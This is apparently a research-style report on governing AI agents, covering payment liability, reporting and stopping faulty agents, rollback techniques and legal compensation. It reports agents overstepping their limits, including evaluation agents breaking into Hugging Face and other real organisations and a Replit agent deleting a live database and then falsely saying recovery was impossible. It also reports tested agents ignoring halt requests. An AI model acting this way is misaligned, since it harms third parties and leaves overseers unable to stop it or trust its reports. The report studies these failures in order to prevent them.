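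EU and UK payment rules normally require strong customer authentication, which means at least two proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Ashurst advises that this applies when an agent starts a payment for someone. For online payments, the bank must generally tie the check to a specific amount and payee, which suits a user approving a finished order but not a mandate that lets the agent choose a hotel and a price next week. The law firm Pinsent Masons, quoted in Glenbrook's *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like*, also considers the requirement poorly suited to agents that make many payments, and expects new rules on consent and liability.

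One existing rule may help users whose agents overspend. If a payment goes through the shop, as card payments do, and the payer's authorisation did not fix the exact amount, she has eight weeks to claim a refund of a charge higher than she could reasonably have expected. An instruction to book "a cheap room" fixes no amount, but a bank might reply that the agent fixed it when it signed the closed mandate. The rule would also not cover a room at the right price in the wrong city.

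The EU has almost finished replacing these rules. *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026* (Sartor and Orban, 2026) reported in September that EU governments and the European Parliament's economic committee had endorsed the final text in spring, but that it had not yet been formally adopted. It projected that companies would have to comply from the first half of 2028. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, payment companies will have to offer spending limits and cover customers' losses if they lack appropriate fraud prevention. This could help a user whose agent pays a scammer, but it offers less to a user whose agent misunderstood her, because there was no fraud to prevent.

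No European rules yet deal specifically with payments made by agents, though Osborne Clarke thinks legislators and supervisors may add some. The UK Treasury has launched a consultation on the subject. Ashurst finds it unclear who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate or misreads an instruction, and advises companies to settle the question in their contracts. A user who accepts an operator's standard terms may therefore agree in advance to bear the loss.

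## Reporting a misbehaving agent and getting it stopped

Disputes over a wrong payment can take weeks, but an agent that is still doing damage needs a faster response. The first person to notice it may have no contract with its operator and may not know who the operator is.

Suppose one copy of the booking agent gets stuck in a loop and makes hundreds of false reservations at the Harbour Inn, a small hotel that has never dealt with the booking firm. The inn looks full, so real guests go elsewhere. The owner has to find someone who can stop the agent tonight and convince them that the complaint is true.

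### What each party can switch off

| Party | What it can switch off | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The inn's website | The agent's access to the inn | The agent's work everywhere else |
| The operator (the booking firm) | The faulty copy, or every copy | Jobs it has handed to other companies' agents |
| The host, which rents computers to the operator | One machine, or the operator's whole account | Copies on other hosts |
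| The model provider | The operator's access to the AI model | Agents that switch to another model |
| The credential issuer | The agent's proof of its identity or permissions | Access to any service that doesn't check the credential |

The inn can block the agent without anyone's permission, but that protects only the inn. The host and the model provider can stop much more, but they may be unable to identify the faulty copy and so risk cutting off thousands that work properly.

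*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a stop that was too broad for a similar reason. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It finished restoring access on 1 July.

A company that runs every agent in a system can stop any of them itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, points out that the company can no longer stop every agent in the system once its agents work alongside other organisations' agents. No central authority can do this on the open internet either.

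### Finding someone to contact

If the agent signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, the inn can see the operator's domain and look for a contact there. RFC 2142, an internet standard from 1997, reserves the address "abuse@" at each domain for complaints about bad behaviour. RFC 9116, from 2022, defines security.txt, a short file at a fixed place on a website that lists a contact for security reports and the date the information expires. But security.txt is meant for people reporting software flaws, so the engineer who reads the inn's complaint may have no control over the booking agent.

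If the agent doesn't sign its requests, the inn still has the internet address they came from. Public registries list an abuse contact for the operator of the network that uses each address, often a cloud company. That company knows its customer and can pass on the complaint.

Hadfield and colleagues propose a more direct route, which could use a form of identity escrow. The inn would send the agent's identifier to a third-party registry that can trace it to a legal person. A legal process to release that person's name would take far too long for the inn, but the registry could forward an urgent complaint to them without revealing who they are.

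*The ai-safety.txt Domain AI Safety Declaration* (Fane, 2026) proposes that websites use a file called ai-safety.txt to tell visiting agents whether the site's content is safe and to give a security contact. An agent could use the contact to report a problem with the inn's website, but the file wouldn't help the inn report the agent.

### Which channels oblige anyone to respond

| Channel | What it does | Does it oblige anyone to act? |
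|---|---|---|
| Abuse mailbox | Receives complaints at a predictable address | No. RFC 2142 only encourages companies to have one |
| security.txt | Publishes a contact for security reports | No |
| Token revocation | Lets a program ask a server to cancel its token | Yes, but only at the request of the program that received the token |
| Shared security signals | Let one company warn another about an unsafe account or session | No. The recipient decides what to do |
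| Model provider's abuse form | Lets outsiders report misuse of a model | Usually only as far as the provider's own policy promises |
| AI incident database | Collects reports for researchers and the public | No |

Shared security signals are signed messages that companies exchange automatically, using specifications from the OpenID Foundation. The booking firm could use them to tell its partner hotels that it had suspended an agent, and the hotels could then end the agent's sessions. But the companies have to set up the connection beforehand, so the Harbour Inn, which has no connection with the firm, would not receive the message.

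An abuse form is useful only if the victim knows which company's model the agent uses. Model providers also look for misuse themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including scams and cyberattacks, that the company found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's own investigators found these cases, so the cases don't show how quickly it handles a complaint from outside the company.

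Incident databases are even further removed from the event. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), consists of an AI-generated summary with a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Such entries help researchers count incidents, but the people who maintain the databases cannot shut down an agent.

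Contracts and laws impose firmer duties. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, requires the companies that sell them to investigate reports of abuse. Since April 2024 they must also act promptly on good evidence of phishing, malware and some other attacks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to accept reports of illegal content, decide on them in good time and tell the reporter the result. Neither rule fits the inn's problem well. False reservations are not on ICANN's list, and the EU rule concerns content that a host stores, such as a scam page, more than the behaviour of a program on a rented machine.

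### From evidence to a confirmed stop

With a cooperative operator, the rest of the complaint might go like this:

1. The inn blocks the agent and saves its requests, with their exact times and any signatures.
2. The inn sends these records to the booking firm and asks it to pause the agent.
3. The firm checks the signatures against its own keys and finds the faulty copy in its logs. If there are no signatures, it compares the times and reservations with its own records.
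4. The firm stops the copy and cancels its tokens.
5. The firm searches for sub-agents and unfinished jobs that the copy started, and stops those too.
6. The firm tells the inn what it has stopped, and the inn watches its own logs for further attempts.

The firm can act before it finishes checking a complaint. Pausing one booking agent for ten minutes does little harm, so a plausible complaint could justify a pause, but a permanent ban should require better evidence.

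If the firm ignores the complaint, the inn can turn to the host. If the host suspends the firm's whole account, the firm needs to know why and have a quick way to appeal. The host could restore the healthy copies while the two sides argue about the faulty one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious test of these arrangements came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The following timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

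| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff trace it to an evaluation but advise that they don't need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal system. It takes the system offline and cancels the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
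| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | OpenAI starts to stop the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their two investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack on its own. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software used AI to pick out the important warnings. Staff then removed the intruder's access, replaced the affected credentials and told law enforcement. They did not know which AI model the attackers were using, so they could not have known which provider's abuse form to use.

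OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the attack only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

The companies identified the source by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left behind and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own evidence. The companies did not use agent IDs, which agents that had broken out of a test would have had little reason to show.

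OpenAI started stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, more than eight days after the break-in began and 22 days after the first alert. Hugging Face had pushed the intruder out, which may have ended the attack on it, but METR also found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. METR did not examine OpenAI's response, so the account of who knew what inside the company is OpenAI's own. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

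When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Other victims may face the same obstacle. Hugging Face switched to an openly available model on its own computers, which helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

OpenAI is building a system that ends an evaluation automatically if staff don't answer an alert quickly. It is also developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by agent or type of test. METR wants independent investigators to examine such incidents. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, but The Decoder reports that METR also suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts.

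### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By 24 July it had found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It notified the victims on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions.

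The first search missed a fourth intrusion, which had happened in January. Anthropic said in its September assessment that it found this case in August while preparing records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It had notified all the affected parties by the time it published the assessment.

A reporting system that relies on complaints would probably have missed at least two of these cases, because the victims had nothing to report. The developer had the evidence all along but took up to seven months to look at it. PyPI, a public software library, responded fastest. One model had uploaded a malicious package there, and PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, without anyone having to identify the agent. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package.

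The models did not reliably stop on their own. One broke off its attack when it concluded that the target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the situation. The model in the January case broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task. Operators could at least give agents a working way to abort a task.

Outside testers can also report incidents. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

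### Copies, sub-agents and private computers

Even a developer can lose track of its own systems. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that everything using the family of models behind the attack was shut down, but six days later they found another version of the model still running.

Sub-agents are harder to find when they run at other companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking one credential should cancel every credential derived from it. If the booking firm revoked its agent's authority, any sub-agents would lose theirs too, whether or not the agent cooperated. But services would have to check for revocations, and an agent could still use credentials from elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials, so cancelling their own would not have been enough.

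Hardware could enforce a stop more directly. The same proposal cites a design by the chip company NVIDIA that monitors agents from a separate part of the system. NVIDIA says the design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted area. The design helps only where the computer's owner has installed it.

An agent that runs a downloaded model on someone's home computer has no cloud host or model provider to cut it off. Websites can block it, and its internet provider might disconnect the household. Hadfield and colleagues suggest freezing the payment accounts of rogue agents, but they warn that strict controls could push agents towards cryptocurrency, which has less oversight. If the owner refuses to stop the agent, someone may have to find the owner and get a court order.

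### False reports and too many reports

A rival could report the booking firm's agents on a busy weekend to get them suspended. Signed requests make it harder to invent evidence, but the rival could set up a website that confuses the agents into making mistakes, then submit genuine records of those mistakes. A host receiving such a complaint could limit the damage by first blocking the agent only from the site that complained.

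Penalties for false reports would also help. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must temporarily stop processing reports from people who often submit clearly unfounded ones. A similar rule for reports about agents would require a reliable way to identify reporters, since a suspended reporter could otherwise return under another name.

AI also makes reports easy to write. RFC 9116 warns that a published security contact can attract spam and automated reports that nobody has checked. Even honest reports could overwhelm an operator if one faulty agent disrupted ten thousand others and each sent a report. The operator could group reports by agent ID and deal first with those that include signed evidence. It should still read the others, since a small hotel may only have a screenshot as evidence.

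Making the stop button easier to reach solves only part of the problem. Perez compares agents with escalators, which anyone may stop by pressing a button. Someone can press it without cause, and the sudden stop can injure riders. People can also fail to press it when they should. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and the man died ten days later.

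### Harm from stopping halfway

Suppose an agent is moving a guest to a different hotel. It has cancelled her old room but not yet booked the new one. Stopping the agent immediately would leave her without a room.

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems in a "safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely specify what counts as one. If an agent is stopped while changing a guest's hotel booking, a safe state would mean that the guest either still has the old room or has the new one booked. An operator could plan for this by having the agent book the new room first and by marking points where it can safely pause. An agent that is breaking into a company should be stopped immediately, even if that leaves some damage to repair.

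### A standard request to stop

A website could also ask the agent itself to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard message for this, called the Recuse Signal. Its "halt" version tells a running agent to issue no more commands, except for the smallest step needed to leave things safe, and to tell its operator what it has done. The message arrives through a channel the agent is already reading, such as the output of its last command.

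Munirathinam tested the message on agents that were checking the health of a server. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, never stopped in 40 attempts. When the message appeared in a command's output, they did not mention it. When it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but carried on. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of attempts. These models are old and the task was harmless, so the results are a poor guide to how often current agents would stop.

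Software outside the model was much more dependable. A program that watched for the halt message and ended the agent's run worked in all 120 attempts, across six models. But the operator has to install such a program, and an attacker could exploit it to stop agents by putting the message on a web page. Requiring a signature from a party the operator recognises would reduce that risk, but would also prevent strangers such as the inn from stopping an agent.

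No general law yet makes operators answer such requests. Perez examined forty sets of AI rules from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully specified how several parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they should preserve or when the system could restart. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act reached the US Congress in July 2026, but Congress has not enacted a federal system for stopping AI.

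Perez also used two language models to classify reports of harm from AI, and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly the technical means in cases involving agents, and mostly the legal authority in cases of economic and informational harm. The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain because AI models made the classifications, but the pattern suggests that a legal duty to stop agents would achieve little unless operators had built a way to do it.

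Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. Authorities would also get emergency powers over the underlying infrastructure, and supervisors and independent evaluators would get access to the evidence needed to justify a stop. These powers suit an attack like the one on Hugging Face better than a night of false reservations, which a regulator is unlikely to hear about before morning. To deal with the reservations, the inn would need a rule requiring the booking firm to read its abuse mailbox and reply within hours.

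## Undoing what an agent did

Blocking the faulty booking agent stops new false reservations at the Harbour Inn but doesn't remove the existing ones. The inn can cancel those itself because they are in its own system, though that won't bring back the guests it has already lost.

### Which actions can be undone

In planning theory, an action is reversible if further actions can restore the starting state (*POLAR*, 2026). That definition is too broad for agents that deal with people. An agent that deletes a message it sent to the wrong customer restores the chat to its earlier state, but the customer may already have read the message.

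Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly: someone has recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting can put it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. When an action doesn't meet these conditions, a second action, such as a refund, may still make up for it at a known cost.

| Class | Example | What remains afterwards |
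|---|---|---|
| Restorable | The agent edits a private file that has a saved earlier version | Nothing |
| Compensable | The agent books a refundable room, then cancels it | The room was briefly off sale, and there may be a small fee |
| Hard to recover | The agent changes an account's access rights and locks the owner out | Lost time, and work for whoever restores access |
| Irreversible | The agent emails a guest's passport number to a stranger | The stranger knows the number |

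A fifth class covers actions that change nothing, such as looking up a price. Physical injury is also irreversible. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that operates a robot, where prevention or compensation may work better than trying to undo the harm.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use through MCP servers. They judged that 333 change nothing. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. These numbers are rough, because AI helped to draft the labels. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, again with AI's help, he agreed with only 75 and rated nearly all the other tools' effects as harder to undo than first labelled.

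### Saved states

The most dependable way to undo a change is to restore a state saved before it. A database can keep a snapshot, which is a full copy of its data at a particular moment. Version-control software such as Git keeps successive versions of a set of files.

But restoring a snapshot also removes whatever other people have changed since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files that an agent's tool had edited and a simulated colleague had then edited. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work every time. A second program restored a file only if nobody had edited it after the agent, so it left the agent's mistake in place. A program that merged the versions removed the mistake and kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

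One task can also change several systems. An agent might edit local files, add rows to a database and call a web service. Each of these systems keeps versions in its own way, or not at all. According to *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), nobody has studied coordinated rollback across such a mix of systems. The paper proposes giving each task an identifier that every system records alongside its changes, so that software can reverse one agent's work without undoing another's.

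Restoring the agent itself can erase its record of actions that still stand. If an operator returns the booking agent to its state before a booking, the agent may book again because it no longer has a record of the first booking, though the hotel does. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and governance, describes attacks that exploit this, including some that revive permissions meant to lapse.

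### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent on Replit, a platform for writing and running software. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but he tried one and it worked.

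Replit had a usable backup, but Lemkin had no reliable way of knowing that while he decided what to do. Someone who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the database by hand. An agent's statement about whether data is recoverable is poor evidence, because a model can give a confident answer without checking.

A worse mistake is to pay for backups for years and find out only after a deletion that they are incomplete, or that the agent had permission to delete them too. To avoid this, a company can regularly restore a backup to a separate machine, compare its records with the live database and time the restoration. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion by Replit's agent unacceptable and said the company was separating development databases from live ones. An agent that makes the same mistake during development should then damage only a test copy.

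### Compensating transactions and the non-refundable rate

An agent cannot take a snapshot of another company's systems, so the usual technique for undoing actions there is the saga, which the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating transaction, an action that offsets it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Leymann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then cannot book a car. If the trip is useless without the car, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight, working backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

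Suppose the booking agent in the hotel case took the four steps below. The software would undo them from the last row up.

| Step | What the agent did | Compensation | What happens at the non-refundable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserved the first room | Cancel it | The hotel cancels the room and keeps the money |
| 2 | Reserved the second room | Cancel it | The hotel cancels the room and keeps the money |
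| 3 | Paid $460 | Request a refund | The hotel refuses |
| 4 | Added the stay to the user's calendar | Delete the entry | This works |

The sequence fails at the refund. If the software went on to cancel both rooms, the user would have paid $460 and have nowhere to sleep. She would do better to keep one room and ask the hotel to make an exception for the other.

Software may not detect that a reversal was incomplete. RAC, the system that Perera and colleagues built, looks for a tool that reverses each action, such as "cancel room" for "book room". If the hotel's cancellation tool reported success, RAC would record the booking as compensated even if the hotel had kept the money. If RAC finds no reversing tool, it treats the action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this simplification because many harmless actions, such as printing text, have no opposite, and an error for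 each would disrupt normal work. But RAC would also treat a hotel booking that can't be cancelled as harmless.

A non-refundable rate is safer to deal with before booking. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would classify actions in advance and require explicit authorisation for any that cannot be compensated. The booking agent could then reserve a refundable room by itself but would need permission for a non-refundable one. As with mandates, this works only if software can read the hotel's refund terms.

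### Delays, escrow and damage limits

Some actions are easier to hold back than to undo. An email program that waits 30 seconds before sending gives its user time to notice a wrong address. *Atomix* (2026) similarly groups an agent's related actions and holds back their effects until no earlier work on the same resource can still arrive. The drawback is that a hotel room, for example, may sell out while the agent's booking is held back.

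Escrow can delay only the payment. A third party could hold the $460 while software compared the booking with the user's instructions, then either pay the hotel or return the money. The hotel might dislike this, because it could not sell the room to anyone else while the payment was in doubt. Chan and colleagues suggest that two users could let their agents trade on condition that an independent party reverses the deal if one agent "jailbreaks" the other, or tricks it into ignoring its rules.

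An operator can also limit how much an agent may do before someone reviews its work, for example to five bookings or $500 in spending. This works well for losses that build up gradually but does little to prevent leaks, since a single email can reveal a secret.

### GoEX

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early design that combines several of these techniques. People usually check an agent's proposed action before it runs, which is difficult if the action is a piece of code. Patil and colleagues argued that checking the result afterwards is often easier. Checking afterwards is reasonable only if the person can reverse a bad result or knows that the damage is limited.

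GoEX runs actions that a language model proposes and has different ways of undoing three kinds of action. For requests to web services, it looks up a reverse request in a table. If there is none, the model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked, for future use. For databases, the user can have the model write a command that reverses the change, or have GoEX hold the change open until the user approves it. GoEX first tests the reversing command on a small imitation of the database. Holding the change open guarantees a clean reversal but may keep other users waiting. For files, the user can choose between a reversing command and Git.

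When an action can't be undone, GoEX restricts the agent's access. If the user asks the agent to send a Slack message, for example, GoEX supplies the credentials for Slack but not those for the user's bank.

Patil and colleagues released the software but did not report how often its reversals worked. One of their examples of undoing an action is deleting a Slack message. Waghmare and Sufi would class sending that message as irreversible if the agent had sent it to outsiders.

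### Does undo work in tests?

Researchers have proposed rollback more often than they have tested it. *Always-On Agents* found rollback in only 27 of the 435 papers it reviewed, and found no shared benchmark for comparing how well agents recover.

The best evidence that undoing helps comes from Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, a system of agents that repair faulty cloud services. STRATUS records the state of the service before each attempted repair, lets an agent run up to 20 commands, and then calculates how serious the remaining problems are:

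*μ* = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service agreements + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights (*w*) set how much each kind of problem counts. STRATUS keeps the repair if *μ* has not risen. Otherwise it reverses the commands, starting with the last, and tries another approach. It rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

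Chen and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab.

| System | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| STRATUS with only one attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| STRATUS with repeated attempts but no undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Best rival agent | 6 of 13 | 223 seconds |

Repeated attempts helped little unless STRATUS first undid the failed ones, which had often made the fault worse. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved half of 18 problems, while the benchmark's own agent solved 9%. That result is less impressive because in eight problems STRATUS relied on restarting failed components, and a restart cleared the simulated faults but would not clear many real ones. Newer models might need fewer attempts than GPT-4o did.

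Cloud services are unusually easy to restore because their software already keeps records of how each component should be set up. Perera and colleagues also tested RAC on a task closer to the hotel case. An agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs. SagaLLM, an earlier system based on sagas, succeeded in one, and ordinary agents failed every time, even with instructions on how to recover. With the more capable GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs, so the test gives no sign that a stronger model makes recovery reliable. Three runs with each model are too few to establish which system is best, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's code before they could test it.

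#### When the agent doesn't know what happened

Sometimes an agent cannot tell whether there is anything to undo. If a hotel books a room but its confirmation gets lost, the agent sees only an error and may book a second room. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message does not by itself prove the action failed.

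*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) simulated lost confirmations in twelve business tasks, such as renewing a subscription. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79% of runs when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation was lost and the software simply retried, these models recovered in only 21% of the runs they could otherwise complete. In 58% of all runs with this method, the retry caused a duplicate, such as a second charge. Two much smaller Llama models recovered twice as often, at 43%, so a model's performance on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how well it recovers.

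The most effective fix was to make servers support idempotency keys, which are labels attached to requests so that the server can recognise a repeat and ignore it. When Sah and colleagues did this for all twelve tasks, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. An agent cannot do this alone, because the hotel's system has to check the key.

In four tasks where a failure interrupted a multi-part job partway through, agents that retried never recovered, with or without keys. Agents that first checked what had already happened recovered in 26% of cases. Sah and colleagues did not test compensating transactions, so their results are better evidence about preventing duplicates than about reversing them.

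### What easy reversal costs

Chan and colleagues expect some sellers to resist rollbacks because cancelled orders make demand harder to predict. A hotel offers a cheaper non-refundable rate partly to avoid this uncertainty. If agents' users could cancel those bookings too, the hotel might raise the price for everyone. Checking each request also takes staff time or computing power. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage rollbacks where the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, as US law already does by letting consumers dispute fraudulent card charges.

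Users could also abuse the system. Someone who finds a cheaper hotel after booking could blame her agent for a choice she had been happy with. A signed mandate that matched the booking would help the hotel show that she had changed her mind.

Even honest people may become careless if someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem called moral hazard. Developers would have less reason to build good oversight into their agents, and users less reason to watch them. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from insurance and offering rollbacks only to users who pay a regular premium, a deductible (a fixed first part of each loss) or a co-payment (a share of the loss).

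Suppose a policy covered the $260 that the user in the hotel case paid above her limit, with a $50 deductible and a 20% co-payment on the rest. She would pay $50 plus 20% of $210, or $92, and the insurer would pay the other $168. Bearing part of the loss would give her some reason to choose her next agent more carefully.

But the user did set a limit, and the agents failed to keep to it. Charging her $92 gives the booking firm no reason to fix its agent. A premium paid by the operator, which rose as its agents made more mistakes, would give the operator a reason to fix them. Chan and colleagues suggest that access to rollbacks could also depend on how reliable an agent has been. Either approach needs good data on agents' mistakes, which a new operator would not have. Deductibles also work poorly for small purchases, because a user whose agent wastes $40 would get nothing back.

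## Contesting an agent's action and getting compensation

A user who has no insurance and can't get a booking reversed has to claim the money from someone. Her chances of recovering it depend largely on her relationship to the agent that caused the loss.

### Three claimants

| Claimant | Likely defendant | What the claimant must prove | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, who asked for one refundable room for up to $200 | The first operator, whose service she uses | Her instruction, a promise or duty that the operator broke, and her loss | Her chat with the agent, the operator's terms and the messages between the two agents |
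| The hotel, if it doesn't get its $460 | The user or the booking firm | That one of them is bound by the order | The order, any mandate and the delegation record |
| A traveller who finds the Harbour Inn full of an agent's false reservations | The booking firm | That the firm owed her a duty of care and that its carelessness caused her loss | The inn's reservations and the firm's logs |

The user has a contract with the first operator but none with the booking firm. The operator can't easily avoid liability by blaming the booking firm, since the operator chose to pass on the job. The operator's terms of service may be a bigger obstacle. According to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026), Target changed its terms in March so that every order from its new shopping assistant counts as authorised by the customer. Target also warns in those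 terms that the assistant may not act as the customer intends.

Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* separates a counterparty's case into three questions: whom the agent acted for, whether it had authority to make this particular purchase, and whether the result amounted to agreement to these terms. Answering the first two will settle many disputes without the third. If the booking firm had no authority to order two rooms for the user, the hotel may still have a claim against the firm, because someone who wrongly purports to act for another is usually liable to those who relied on them.

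The traveller's position is the weakest. Negligence law is the usual route for people without a contract, but courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, such as the price of a more expensive room elsewhere. She would have a better case if the agent had damaged her property or leaked her passport number. She may also never learn that an agent was involved.

### Who is bound by what software says

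The best-known ruling on an automated statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. A page linked from the same answer ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

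Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the company's website and that the company was responsible for everything on it.

Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was inaccurate, that the company had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. The central evidence was a screenshot of the chat. Air Canada said its contract terms protected it but didn't produce them, so that defence failed. It also offered no evidence of the correct fare, and Rivers inferred that any such evidence would not have helped it. He awarded C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest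 and fees.

A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and this one concerned bad advice rather than a purchase. Its reasoning would still apply to a shop whose own agent quotes the wrong price. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when their chatbots give made-up answers.

### Who is bound by what software orders

Legislators dealt with automated contracting long before AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every US state except New York has enacted, lets two programs form a contract even if no person reviews what they do.

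The act also lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's software cancel the contract if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must report it promptly and not keep the benefit. Companies cannot remove this right by making customers liable for all errors, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points out, so terms like Target's may not always be enforceable.

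But the rule covers an error by an individual, and in the hotel case software made the mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses whether a purchase binds the user when her agent fills a gap in its instructions and buys far more than she wanted. UETA's wording gives her a good argument only if a court treats the agent's mistake as her own.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, offers a more recent answer in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). It is a template, with no legal force until a country enacts it. A court would apply it in this order:

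1. If the parties have agreed on a way to attribute automated actions, the court follows it.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. That person cannot avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected.
4. Under an optional article, the other side cannot rely on the action if two conditions hold: the person could not reasonably have expected it, and the other side knew or should have known that the person didn't expect it.

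UNCITRAL's guide lists factors for deciding who "uses" a system, including who deployed it, who controls how it operates and who benefits. These factors conflict in the hotel case, because the booking firm deployed and controls its agent but the user gets the room. A court could attribute the order to the firm and then apply ordinary agency law to decide whether the firm was acting for the user. The guide leaves that law in place and separates attribution from liability, so the order could be attributed to the firm without the firm having to pay for it.

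The optional article would probably not help the user, even though she had no reason to expect two rooms, because the hotel had no reason to suspect a mistake. The hotel would have known about the mistake if it had received a mandate for one room.

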